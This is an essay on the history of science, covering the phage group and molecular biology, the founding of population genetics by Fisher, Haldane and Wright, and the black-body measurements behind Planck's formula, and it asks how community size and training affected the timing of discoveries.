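If mutations happen earlier, a mutant has time to multiply. Suppose that a culture doubles g times and ends with N bacteria, and that each bacterium has a small chance μ of mutating in each generation. There were N/2ᵏ bacteria k generations before the end. They produced about μN/2ᵏ mutants, each of which left 2ᵏ resistant descendants. Every generation therefore adds the same average number of resistant bacteria, μN, but the early ones add it in rare large families. The number of mutations has a variance equal to its mean,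 and multiplying a number by 2ᵏ multiplies its variance by the square of 2ᵏ, so that generation adds

(μN/2ᵏ) × (2ᵏ)² = μN × 2ᵏ

to the variance. Summed over all g generations, the mean is gμN and the variance is μN(2ᵍ − 1). After ten doublings the variance is already about a hundred times the mean. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, worked out a fuller version for continuous growth, which allows for the fact that very early mutations are unlikely to turn up in only a few cultures. They compared the situation to a slot machine, which usually pays out little and occasionally pays a jackpot.

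As a control, they took ten samples from one large culture, where any variation could come only from sampling and counting. The table compares three such controls with the sets of separate cultures that had the lowest and highest variances of those listed in Greenspan and Kukan's *Historical Highlight* (2024).

| Source of the bacteria | Mean number resistant | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One culture, ten samples | 16.7 | 15 |
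| One culture, ten samples | 51.4 | 27 |
| One culture, ten samples | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Separate cultures, lowest variance | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| Separate cultures, highest variance | 62 | 3,498 |

In the last set, individual cultures had between 10 and 183 resistant bacteria. That spread is expected if the mutations arose before exposure to the virus, but is far too wide if the virus caused the resistance. The test also gave biologists a way to measure mutation rates. If the average culture has m mutations, the share of cultures with none is e⁻ᵐ. So if 37 per cent of cultures have no resistant bacteria, the average is one mutation per culture. Dividing that average by the number of bacteria in a culture gives the mutation rate.

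Biologists had argued about the question since the early 1920s, and they already had the plates, bacteria and statistics needed to answer it. By the tests Zuckerman and Lederberg proposed, the answer looks up to twenty years overdue. The delay probably came from how bacteriologists interpreted their results. Even Luria and Delbrück first saw the large day-to-day swings as a failure to reproduce an experiment. Luria had the idea, and Delbrück sent back a worked-out theory within two weeks of hearing it. A bacteriologist without a mathematical partner might have kept trying to eliminate the variation.

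They were also lucky in their choice of strain. Greenspan and Kukan point out that about half of all bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR-Cas, that responds to contact with a virus. The strain Luria used has no working version of it, and a strain with a working version would have given a much less clear result.

### Seven phages and a summer course

Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, joined them in 1943. Most phage workers then used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it hard to combine results from different laboratories. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated an agreement, which members called the phage treaty, to concentrate on seven phages (T1 to T7) and a single host, strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

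Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he had no biology students. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on research. In 1945 he started a summer course at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, thought that Delbrück had seen in the early 1940s that the usual academic route would not bring him students fast enough to keep up the momentum.

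Hayes's memoir supplies most of the numbers for the group's growth.

| Date | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1940 | 2 | Delbrück and Luria |
| 1943 | 3 | The same two with Hershey |
| 1947 | 8 | Participants in the first phage meeting |
| 1945–1954 | About 130 | Students in the first ten courses |
| 1945–1954 | At least 30 | Those students who became established in phage or bacterial genetics |
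| 1945–1970 | Over 400 | Students in all 26 courses |

Nearly a quarter of the early students stayed in the field, a high share for a summer course, though some had probably decided to stay before they came.

Mullins, a sociologist, used the phage group to build a general account of how a specialty grows. In the first stage, which he called the paradigm group, at least two established scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, whether or not they are in touch. For the phage group, this stage lasted until about 1945. Next comes a network, in which scientists work together in pairs and threes and take on students. The network becomes a cluster when members see themselves as a group and gather in a few places, each typically with three or more people with doctorates and some graduate students. Finally, the students find posts elsewhere, and the work becomes a specialty with regular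 training and recruitment. Mullins found that more than 40 per cent of the phage group were physicists and that most members did not stay long. At the network stage, hardly any of them worked together in groups larger than three.

Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, objects that "the phage group" is a label people applied afterwards, so its size depends on whom a historian includes. He also thinks Mullins made the group's growth look too natural, when Delbrück and his allies had planned to bring physicists' methods into biology. The entrance test and the course support his point about planning. The high turnover matters more for comparing community sizes, because it made the total number of people who ever did phage work much larger than the number doing it in any one year.

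William Summers's recent history of the American Phage Group gives more room to members other than its three leaders. Arun (2024), in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, praises the book for this and for covering the methods, phage work in other countries and the small number of women. Including more members makes the group look less like three men with followers, but it does not by itself show which results the later theory needed.

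Many of the physicists had come to the field hoping that the study of heredity would reveal new laws of physics. Schrödinger's book had suggested it would, and Delbrück still thought this possible in 1949. Nobody found any new laws, but the hope attracted able people to a problem that was eventually solved with ordinary chemistry.

### Avery, Hershey and Chase

An extract from one type of pneumonia bacterium could give another type a new outer coat, which its descendants inherited. After years of purifying the extract, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, identified the active substance as DNA and published the result in 1944.

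The phage group knew of this early because Avery had described the work in a 1943 letter to his brother Roy, a microbiologist at Vanderbilt, who showed it to Delbrück. Hayes gives several reasons why Delbrück and Luria did not act on it. The effect concerned one trait in one species, and traces of protein might have been responsible. Most chemists thought that DNA repeated the same four bases over and over, which would leave no room for complicated instructions. Luria added that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably without quite knowing it.

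In a 1946 lecture Delbrück admitted that he had no way to tell how many phages were inside a bacterium before it burst. August Doermann, his only recruit at Vanderbilt, found a way between 1949 and 1952 by breaking infected cells open at intervals. He found no infectious particles for about the first twelve minutes after infection. The phage evidently broke apart as it entered the cell, which raised the question of which part was responsible for making new phages.

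Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, answered it with radioactive labels. Phage protein contains sulphur but almost no phosphorus, and DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur. Hershey and his assistant Martha Chase labelled the two elements in phage T2, let the phages attach to bacteria, and spun the mixture in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever was still outside the cells.

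| Label | Torn off by the blender | Passed on to the new phages |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur (protein) | 75 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |
| Phosphorus (DNA) | 15 per cent | 30 per cent or more |

The bacteria still produced phages afterwards, so the part of the phage needed for reproduction was already inside them. Hershey and Chase had not determined whether other material without sulphur also entered, and they wrote only that the DNA "has some function".

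A quarter of the sulphur stayed with the bacteria, and Hayes considers the experiment less rigorous than Avery's. But it used a standard phage and came from a member of the group, and it convinced people whom Avery had not. The phage workers' distaste for biochemistry may have delayed them by eight years. A larger group would probably have been delayed too if all the newcomers had learned the same tastes on the same course.

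Biology as a whole lost less time. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, names Erwin Chargaff, André Boivin and Joshua Lederberg among those who turned to DNA because of Oswald Avery. Cobb knows of no competitor who could have taken Avery's approach, but thinks that Roy Avery or a close colleague might have continued the work if Oswald Avery had died in 1934. If nobody had, the date of Hershey and Chase's experiment, 1952, suggests that linking DNA to heredity would have taken about eight years longer. The delay might have been greater still, since Hershey knew of Avery's result.

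### The other communities

Discovering the double helix required people who could work out the shapes of molecules. X-ray crystallographers do this from the pattern a substance makes when it scatters X-rays. William Astbury, at Leeds, proposed structures for keratin, the protein in wool and nails, and in the 1930s his laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. He noticed that the units of nucleic acids had nearly the same spacing as those of proteins and wrongly guessed that this match was the key to how genes copy themselves.

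Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, argued in 1936 that a protein works only when its long chain folds into the right shape. In 1951 he found a common form of that folding, the alpha helix, partly by building scale models. Watson and Crick adopted his model-building method at a Cambridge laboratory full of crystallographers. Watson had been Luria's student and shared the phage group's conviction that the gene was the problem to solve. Crick, a former physicist, knew how helices scatter X-rays. They relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs from London and on Chargaff's measurements of the bases. In their model of DNA, two chains wind round each other, and each base on one chain fits only one kind of partner on the other. Either chain can therefore serve as a pattern for a new copy of the other.

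A group at the Pasteur Institute in Paris studied lysogeny, in which a phage inserts its DNA into the bacterium's own instead of killing its host at once. The cell then copies the phage DNA at every division until some change in conditions activates the virus. Arun writes that the American phage group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their plans for the field. André Lwoff had met the group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and began to study lysogeny around 1949. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, credits Lwoff's colleagues François Jacob and Jacques Monod with opening up the question of how cells switch genes on and off, which geneticists had hardly studied.

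Biochemists worked out how cells make proteins and copy DNA. One participant's memoir, *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, describes Delbrück's circle and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg as two groups that hardly exchanged information. This may overstate the divide in the field as a whole, because Herman Kalckar, a Danish biochemist, had attended the first phage course.

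### Who founded the field?

In 1966 John Cairns, Gunther Stent and Watson edited a book of essays in Delbrück's honour called *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*. The title implied that the subject had begun with Delbrück's group. John Kendrew, who had found the first protein structure, objected in a 1967 review that the book left out the crystallographers. In 1968 Stent distinguished a structural approach from an informational one, but still gave the phage workers the leading part in the informational approach. Seymour Cohen, a biochemist who had himself worked on phages, argued in 1975 that such histories neglected biochemistry.

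Part of the quarrel is over what "molecular biology" means. Olby traces the name to Warren Weaver, director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, who used it in 1938 for a broad programme of the foundation. In that sense the field included Astbury and Pauling, and anyone applying new physical instruments to cells. After 1953 the name usually meant the narrower study of how DNA stores and transmits instructions for proteins. The phage group has a much better claim to the field in this sense. Even in this narrower field, some biochemists complained that molecular biologists were practising biochemistry "without a licence".

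The answer changes the number of core contributors several times over. The figures below are rough.

| What counts as the founding | Who is included | Core contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Phage genetics, to 1952 | Delbrück, Luria, Hershey and their closest colleagues | 5 to 10 |
| The double helix, 1953 | The main phage workers, Avery's group, the crystallographers and chemists of DNA, Watson and Crick | About 15 |
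| The complete code, 1966 | All of these, the Paris group and the biochemists of protein synthesis | 25 to 30 |

The middle row best fits the definition of a founding theory, because the double helix gave biologists their shared framework. If the double helix is the founding theory, the phage group did not found molecular biology alone. One of the two people who solved the structure came from the group, and one of the group's experiments focused attention on DNA, but the pair worked out the structure from X-ray photographs and chemistry. Arun reaches a similar view, and finds it odd that Summers calls the group "the founders" in his subtitle when his own book shows how many others were involved.

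### Twenty-four members and an outsider

After 1953 an obvious question was how a sequence of four bases could specify twenty amino acids. Pairs of bases give only 4² = 16 combinations, which is too few, but triplets give 4³ = 64. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow, who had shared rooms with Delbrück in Copenhagen, set up the RNA Tie Club with Watson to find the rule. It had twenty full members, one for each amino acid, and four honorary members, one for each base. Members circulated ideas among themselves before publishing.

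In the club's best paper, written in 1955, Crick predicted a set of small adaptor molecules, each able to hold one amino acid and recognise one group of bases. Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, biochemists in Boston, found the adaptor, transfer RNA, before they had heard of his prediction. An encyclopedia article, *RNA Tie Club*, says instead that experiments on Crick's idea led to the discovery.

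The most elegant guess about the genetic code was wrong. In 1957 Crick and two colleagues asked how a cell determines where each triplet begins. They proposed that only some triplets code for an amino acid, chosen so that reading from the wrong place always gives triplets that don't. This rules out AAA and the three other triplets that repeat a single letter, because AAAAAA could be read from several places. The remaining 60 triplets form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. Repeating any triplet in a set produces the other two when read from a different place, so at most one triplet in each set can code for an amino acid. The code can therefore specify at most 20 amino acids, which is exactly the number that proteins are built from.

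Marshall Nirenberg, at the US National Institutes of Health, belonged to neither the club nor the phage group. He and his postdoctoral colleague Heinrich Matthaei had an extract of broken *E. coli* cells that still made protein when they added RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that carries instructions from the genes. RNA has the base uracil (U) where DNA has thymine. According to Sharrer, on 27 May 1961 Matthaei added an artificial RNA made only of U to twenty tubes, each with a different radioactive amino acid. Only the tube with labelled phenylalanine produced radioactive protein, so a run of U's coded for phenylalanine, even though Crick's scheme had ruled out UUU as meaningless.

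Nirenberg announced the result in Moscow that August. Crick and Sydney Brenner had worked on the code since 1953, Nautilus notes, and had lost to someone hardly known in their circle. Within months, they and their colleagues used phage T4 to show that adding one or two bases to a gene ruins it, while adding three can restore it. This was good evidence that cells read bases in threes, which the experiment with U's had left open.

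The rest of the code took five years to decipher. *Historical review* (Nirenberg, 2004) describes two stages. In the first, Nirenberg's laboratory made RNA with bases in random order but known proportions. If three quarters of the bases are U and one quarter are C, then UUU makes up 27/64 of the triplets, and UUC, UCU and CUU make up 9/64 each. The amount of each amino acid in the resulting protein therefore gave a clue to which bases its triplets contained, but not to their order. In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to determine the order. A single triplet of known sequence can make the cell's protein-building particles bind the matching transfer RNA, and a filter catches the particles along with the labelled amino acid that the transfer RNA carries.

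More people clearly helped at this stage, because there were 64 triplets to test and laboratories could test them independently. Severo Ochoa, who already had a Nobel Prize, started a rival effort in New York soon after the Moscow meeting and continued it until 1964, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten Code Cracker*. Colleagues at the National Institutes of Health put aside some of their own work to help Nirenberg, and Har Gobind Khorana's group in Wisconsin made RNA with known repeating sequences. By 1966 the laboratories had identified the amino acid for each of 61 triplets. The other three mark the end of a protein.

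### What growth, standards and training added

The club had more famous members than any of these laboratories, but in seven years of theorising it had not matched a single triplet to an amino acid. It lacked a working cell extract, which more theorists would not have supplied. Another biochemist with Nirenberg's system might have tried artificial RNA a year or two earlier. After May 1961 the same community could use almost any number of competent chemists, and within months at least two laboratories were competing to decipher the code.

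It is harder to show that size mattered in the 1940s. The fluctuation test and the blender experiment each took two people. Before 1940, the group had too few people to survive the loss of one, as the departures of Burnet, Schlesinger and Ellis had shown. By the late 1950s, it no longer depended on its founder. Edgar and Wood, in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*, describe how work at Caltech continued under Robert Edgar when Delbrück turned to fungi.

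The phage treaty took little effort to adopt, and the group was then small enough to fit around a table. It let researchers who didn't know each other build on one another's results, and by 1968 Caltech and other laboratories had identified about 80 of an estimated 150 genes in T4 alone. But the treaty also narrowed what researchers saw. The standard phages kill their hosts, so someone who studied only those would never encounter lysogeny, and progress on it depended on a group in Paris with its own practices.

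Training probably sped up progress more than the other two did in the years before 1953. One instructor taught physicists to do phage experiments in a few weeks each summer, at a time when Delbrück had gained only one recruit at his own university. That recruit later solved the problem that had defeated Delbrück. But the course also passed on the founders' dislike of biochemistry, and it rarely reached the biochemists who eventually deciphered the genetic code.

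## Population genetics, 1918–1932

Population genetics is the mathematics of how the genes in a population change from one generation to the next. It joined Darwin's natural selection to Gregor Mendel's rules of inheritance. Three people did most of the founding work: Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane in England, and Sewall Wright in the United States. They used fairly simple mathematics and needed few new experiments, which raises the question of why nobody had completed this work earlier.

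### Biometricians and Mendelians

Mendel explained the results of his pea experiments by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait, one from each parent. A plant with one factor for round seeds and one for wrinkled seeds has round seeds, because "round" is dominant and "wrinkled" is recessive. When two such plants breed, a quarter of their offspring get two "wrinkled" factors, so wrinkled seeds reappear. Biologists now call the factors genes and their different versions alleles.

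When biologists rediscovered these rules in 1900, the leading researchers on heredity in Britain were the biometricians, who measured traits that vary continuously, such as height. Francis Galton had found that children differ from the average height about two thirds as much as their parents do. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* gives the example of parents who average 9 cm above the mean and have children who average 6 cm above it. Karl Pearson and the zoologist Raphael Weldon, who led the biometricians, agreed with Darwin that evolution works by selection among small differences. They doubted that Mendel's separate factors could produce smooth variation. William Bateson, who led the Mendelians, accepted that selection occurs but thought new features arise in sudden jumps.

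The quarrel became personal. In his 1904 presidential address to the zoologists of the British Association, Bateson attacked gradual evolution, and Weldon argued with him on the spot. According to *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, the chairman could not calm the audience and announced, "Let them fight it out!" Weldon died of pneumonia two years later.

Darwin's followers needed Mendel's theory to answer an objection to natural selection. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had argued that if children are a blend of their parents, variation soon disappears. Blending would halve the variance in every generation, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten. Mendel's factors do not blend, so the objection fails. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* points out, the early Mendelians had such a low opinion of natural selection that they did not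 notice their theory had answered Jenkin.

### Early answers that few people used

Udny Yule, a former student of Pearson's, tried to reconcile the two sides in 1902. He found that when the offspring of hybrids go on breeding at random, the ratio of three dominants to one recessive stays the same. *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy* quotes his conclusion that Mendel's laws "lead directly to a special case" of Pearson's law of heredity. In 1904 Pearson assumed complete dominance and calculated a correlation of one third between parent and child, but his measurements gave about one half. Yule replied in 1906 that the gap closes if dominance is incomplete. Pearson still held that the two theories were inconsistent, although Sarkar (2002), in *Evolutionary Theory in the 1920s*, describes his attempt to derive one from the other as half-hearted.

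In 1908 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently generalised Yule's ratio. If two alleles have frequencies p and q, random mating gives the three possible pairs in the proportions

p² : 2pq : q²

and the proportions then stay the same until something disturbs them. If 1 per cent of people show a recessive trait, for example, q is 0.1, and 18 per cent of people carry one hidden copy. The rule shows that sexual reproduction does not use up variation. It leaves open whether selection can do anything with that variation.

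H. T. J. Norton, another Cambridge mathematician, took up selection. By 1910 he had an equation for how the frequency of a recessive allele changes when a fraction k of the recessives fail to survive:

qₙ₊₁ = (qₙ − kqₙ²) / (1 − kqₙ²)

Norton's table, published in *Mimicry in Butterflies* (Punnett, 1915), showed that even weak selection changes a population surprisingly fast. The table was still all Norton had published when Haldane began his own work in 1924.

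By 1915, different people had answered each part of the quarrel, but no one had put the answers together. Weinberg published in the journal of a natural history society in Württemberg, and Norton's table was an appendix to a book on butterflies. Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, thinks that Yule and Weinberg would have done more for the subject if other people had known their work.

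### Fisher's many small genes

Fisher had read Darwin at school but studied mathematics at Cambridge because he thought it would give a biologist a firmer base than biology with some mathematics added, according to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. In 1918 he showed how Mendel's factors could produce smooth variation. If each copy of one allele adds a little to height, a single gene gives three heights and ten such genes give 21, with the middle heights by far the most common. As the number of genes grows, the steps become too small to see and the distribution approaches a bell curve.

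Fisher then calculated how closely relatives should resemble each other. He divided the variance in a trait into a part V_A, from the separate effects of alleles, and a part V_D, from dominance. In modern notation, and ignoring the environment, the correlations are

parent and child: ½V_A / (V_A + V_D)

brothers and sisters: (½V_A + ¼V_D) / (V_A + V_D)

With no dominance, both formulas give one half. With complete dominance and equally common alleles, V_D is half of V_A and the first formula gives one third, which was Pearson's figure. Fisher also allowed for tall people tending to marry each other, which raises the correlations, and his predictions roughly agreed with the biometricians' measurements.

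Sarkar thinks the result was less complete than biologists later assumed. Fisher did not recover the exact form of Pearson's law, and he assumed a practically infinite number of genes, each with a tiny, independent effect. Still, biologists no longer had a good reason to think that Mendel's factors ruled out gradual evolution.

Fisher's 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, added a general theorem about the speed of selection. If a share p of the population has an advantage s over the rest, p rises by about sp(1 − p) in one generation. The population's average fitness therefore rises by about s²p(1 − p), which is the variance in fitness. Fisher held that the same rule covers any number of genes, as long as one counts only the variance from their separate effects. Biologists argued for decades about what he had proved. Haldane's review, *Mathematical Darwinism*, placed the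 book among those that start new branches of science even though they are often inaccurate in detail.

### How fast selection works

Haldane was a biochemist at Cambridge. In *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (Haldane, 1924), the first of ten papers, he set out to show that selection could have produced the known changes in the time available. His simplest model covers organisms that do not mix their genes by mating. If type A has a small advantage k over type B, the ratio of A to B grows in n generations by a factor of about e^(kn). To go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, A has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. With an advantage of 1 per cent,

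n = ln 9,801 / 0.01 ≈ 920 generations

The table applies Haldane's formulas to an advantage of 1 per cent. An allele with a tenth of that advantage takes ten times as long to spread. Alleles also spread more slowly in organisms that mate at random, because these organisms can carry a recessive allele without expressing it.

| Favoured type | Generations from 1% to 50% | Generations from 50% to 99% | Total |
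|---|---|---|---|
| No mating | 460 | 460 | 920 |
| Dominant | 480 | 1,170 | 1,650 |
| Recessive | 1,170 | 480 | 1,650 |

A favoured dominant allele spreads more slowly near the end because most of the surviving recessive alleles are in carriers, where selection does not act against them. Even if individuals with two recessive alleles never breed, their share of the population takes about a thousand generations to fall from a quarter to one in a million. But most species have existed for far more than 1,650 generations, so slight advantages had plenty of time to spread.

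Haldane also estimated the strength of selection from an observed change. A dark form of the peppered moth was first found in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the pale form there by about 1900. He assumed a rise from 1 to 99 per cent in fifty generations and found that at least three dark moths must have survived for every two pale ones. Biologists usually assumed advantages of 1 per cent or less. In *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* (Haldane, 1964), he complained that they had not taken his result seriously until 1957, after field experiments in a blackened wood had found an even larger advantage.

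These models leave out chance, which matters most while an allele is rare. In 1927 Haldane estimated that a single new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. But the same mutation can recur. A species of 300,000 has 600,000 copies of each gene, so if one copy in 100,000 mutates, the mutation occurs six times in every generation. On average, one would become established about every eight generations, a short time compared with the hundreds of generations it needs to spread.

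### Wright and small populations

Wright came to the subject from the US Department of Agriculture, where he studied inbreeding in guinea pigs and livestock. In a small herd, an allele can become common or disappear because of which animals happen to breed. This process, called genetic drift, removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the variation in each generation in a population of N animals, which is 1 per cent for 50 animals and one part in a million for 500,000.

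Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, brought drift, selection, mutation and migration together in one formula. Leaving out migration, and in modern notation, it is

φ(q) = C e^(4Nsq) q^(4Nv−1) (1 − q)^(4Nu−1)

φ(q) is the long-run probability that the allele has frequency q. Each copy of the allele gives an advantage s, v and u are the rates of mutation to and from it, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. Selection affects the distribution only through the product 4Ns. With an advantage of 1 per cent, 4Ns is 0.4 in a population of ten animals, so chance dominates. In a population of ten thousand it is 400, so selection dominates.

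Wright concluded that a single large population is a poor setting for continued evolution. He pictured a landscape where each point is a combination of gene frequencies and its height is the population's average fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, so it can get stuck on a low peak. If the species consists of many small groups, genetic drift can carry one across a valley to a higher peak, and its migrants can then spread the better combination.

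Fisher disagreed. He thought that evolution happens mostly by weak selection on many genes in large populations, and that a changing environment keeps altering which combinations are best, so populations do not stay stuck. He and Wright also argued about why most harmful mutations are recessive. Genes to Genomes notes that their conflict was sometimes bitter and lasted for the rest of Fisher's life. Haldane thought that no single model fitted every case. In a 2016 commentary on *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, Barton describes the peaks and the role of migration as open questions and doubts that Wright's process operates in nature.

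### Three theorists and a few others

Fisher, Haldane and Wright worked separately but read one another's papers. In 1921 Wright published correlations that were special cases of Fisher's 1918 results. According to *Wright, Sewall*, he had formed most of his later ideas by 1925, but teaching at the University of Chicago took up his time and his long manuscript on selection sat unpublished. Haldane's papers made much of it obsolete. The overlap also helped correct an error. In 1922 Fisher had calculated a rate of drift that was too slow by a factor of two, and he corrected it in 1930 after Wright had reached the right rate by a different method.

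The idea that exactly three people founded the subject comes largely from Haldane. In his 1932 book *The Causes of Evolution*, he called himself one of the three who knew most about the mathematical theory of selection. In a scathing review, unpublished at the time, Fisher guessed that some 300 readers had absorbed everything of value in the three men's work and might understand it better than they did. Sarkar adds that Herbert Jennings, and Edward Wentworth with B. L. Remick, published results on breeding systems in 1916 independently of the three. From Yule to Wright, perhaps fifteen to twenty authors were active over thirty years, with probably no more than five or six at any one time.

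Sergei Chetverikov's group in Moscow reached some of the same conclusions. In 1926 he argued that wild populations carry a large hidden store of recessive mutations, and his students looked for them by inbreeding wild fruit flies. One of the students, Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, later wrote the 1935 paper on mutation with Max Delbrück. Chetverikov's paper was in Russian, which few people outside the Soviet Union could read, according to Daily Kos' *The History of Evolutionary Biology*. The Soviet police arrested him in 1929, and the group broke up. The three Western theorists therefore lost a partner who was testing the theory on wild populations, which they mostly did not do themselves.

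Experimental geneticists far outnumbered the theorists, and there were probably hundreds of them by the 1920s. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York had mapped the genes of fruit flies, and breeders had produced most of the facts the theorists used. The theory had three core contributors on a strict count, and a generous count would add Yule, Weinberg, Hardy, Norton and Chetverikov.

### Why there were so few

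The mathematics was not the main obstacle. In his 1964 essay, Haldane said that he, Fisher and Wright had chosen assumptions that let them use elementary methods, and that their work would not impress a mathematician. Some of the work, especially Wright's formula, required harder mathematics. But Norton had his equation fourteen years before Haldane's first paper, and many mathematics graduates could have developed it further.

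Training explains more of why so few people worked on the subject. Most biologists could not follow algebra, and mathematicians had little reason to learn genetics. Haldane complained that the mathematicians who did look at the subject spent their time proving that solutions exist. Hardy wrote one short note and seems to have thought the point too obvious to pursue further. The three founders had unusual combinations of mathematics and biology. Fisher was a mathematician who had grown up reading Darwin, Haldane was a biochemist who had studied mathematics, and Wright was an animal breeder who taught himself most of the mathematics he used.

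Lack of interest probably mattered as much. In 1922 Bateson still publicly doubted that natural selection could explain the origin of species, and laboratory geneticists had plenty of other rewarding work, so there was little reason to calculate how fast selection acts. Sarkar suggests that Haldane cared about the question because religious writers such as Hilaire Belloc were telling newspaper readers that Darwin's theory was dead. The evidence is circumstantial, but this explanation fits Haldane's emphasis on whether there had been enough time for selection to work.

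Yule had stated the problem clearly by 1902, sixteen years before Fisher's first paper and thirty before Haldane's book. Five or ten more people with Norton's training and Fisher's interests could probably have shortened the wait by ten years. A hundred more fly breeders would have made much less difference, since the theorists already had more facts than they were using. Without one of Fisher, Haldane and Wright, the results on selection might have come only a few years later, because Wright's manuscript covered some of the same ground as Haldane's early papers. Wright's picture of a species divided into small groups might have taken much longer without him, because neither of the others was inclined to look for it.

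The community's small size had another drawback. Fisher showed in 1922 that selection keeps two alleles in a population if carriers of both are fitter than carriers of only one. Many biologists came to treat this as the usual reason for lasting variation. Forty years later, Haldane and Suresh Jayakar found that selection whose direction changes from year to year can sometimes have the same effect. Haldane admitted that he could have done the calculation in 1920, and thought his explanation might then have become the standard one, although the mechanism is probably rarer.

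### What the modern synthesis owed to mathematics

The theory reached most biologists through other people's books. In *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937), Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had moved from Russia to join Morgan's laboratory, applied Wright's ideas to wild populations and left out most of the algebra. Julian Huxley named the movement in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942). Ernst Mayr's book on the formation of species appeared the same year, and George Gaylord Simpson's book on fossils followed in 1944. When geneticists, naturalists and palaeontologists met at Princeton in 1947, about fifteen years after Haldane's book, most of them already accepted that selection on Mendelian variation could explain evolution.

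Scholars disagree about how much these biologists owed to the mathematics. The historian William Provine argued in 1971 that Fisher, Haldane and Wright took the decisive step by reconciling biometry with Mendelian genetics. Mayr gave the credit to naturalists such as himself and Bernhard Rensch. In 1959 he asked what precisely the mathematical school had contributed, and in 1963 he criticised "beanbag genetics", the habit of treating a population's genes as loose beans in a bag. He argued that considering genes one at a time is misleading because a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it.

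Haldane replied that verbal arguments about evolution often go wrong without anybody noticing. For example, multiplying the mutation rate by the population size undermines the plausible-sounding claim that mutation sets the pace of evolution. He had also used the balance between mutation and selection to make the first estimate of a human mutation rate. He conceded that beanbag genetics does not explain how genes interact in the body, and that Mayr had persuaded him that one species rarely splits into two without a geographical barrier.

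Mayr was right about the formation of species, which the early models barely addressed, and many naturalists of the 1940s had probably never worked through one of Wright's equations. But they could take for granted that small advantages spread fast enough, because calculation had settled a question that Bateson's generation had doubted. Dobzhansky also depended on the mathematics directly. He and Wright wrote a series of joint papers in the 1940s on how far wild flies travel and how often harmful mutations arise in them. Sarkar rejects Mayr's account but also thinks Provine made the three theorists too alike. He considers *The Causes of Evolution* the founding document because Haldane combined the mathematics with chromosomes, biochemistry and fossils, which neither Fisher nor Wright attempted. Haldane joked in 1964 that a future historian might blame the theorists for putting too much energy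 into algebra and too little into explaining it.

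## Whether experiments or theorizing set the pace

A founding theory needs measurements, mathematics, a well-stated question and somebody to put them together. More theorists can shorten only the part of the wait that comes after the first three are available. If a decisive measurement came last, extra theorists in the years before it would mostly have been guessing. It therefore helps to find which of the three came last and measure the time from then until the theory.

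People explain the timing of new theories in several ways. Kuhn argued that scientists build a new theory after anomalies shake their confidence in the old one. Others think theory has to come first because scientists cannot tell which facts matter without one. Some historians think instruments matter most. Some alignment writers suspect that a breakthrough needs a long run of incremental improvements first.

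### Lamps, cavities and Planck's formula

Planck found his formula for black-body radiation on the day he heard about the measurements that required it. The historian Dieter Hoffmann traces those measurements to the lighting industry in an essay in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000). In 1888 a German association of gas and water tradesmen asked the new national standards institute in Berlin to find a reliable unit of brightness, because the brightness of the standard lamp varied with humidity and air pressure. The institute's physicists hoped to replace the lamp with a hot black body, whose glow depends only on its temperature, but no natural object is perfectly black.

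Gustav Kirchhoff had worked out the principle of a substitute for a black body by about 1860. The radiation inside a closed cavity with walls at a single temperature is the same as a black body's, and a small hole lets some of it out. Yet experimenters went on blackening metal sheets until 1895, when Wien and Otto Lummer proposed heating a cavity instead. Lummer later found it curious that such a small step had taken nearly forty years. By 1898 he and his colleagues had cavities for temperatures from −188 °C to about 1,500 °C. They measured the radiation with platinum strips a thousandth of a millimetre thick, whose electrical resistance changes as they warm. The best detectors responded to a change of one ten-millionth of a degree.

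Wien's formula fails badly only at long wavelengths. At 1,600 kelvin it is about 1 per cent too low at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, 22 per cent too low at 6 and 84 per cent too low at 50. Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim reported systematic discrepancies in 1899, but Friedrich Paschen, in Hannover, still found good agreement. In the summer of 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum reached about 50 micrometres by bouncing the radiation repeatedly off crystals such as rock salt, which strongly reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths. Rubens visited Planck on 7 October and described the results. Planck sent him the new formula on a postcard that evening, and a day or two later Rubens came back to say it fitted the measurements.

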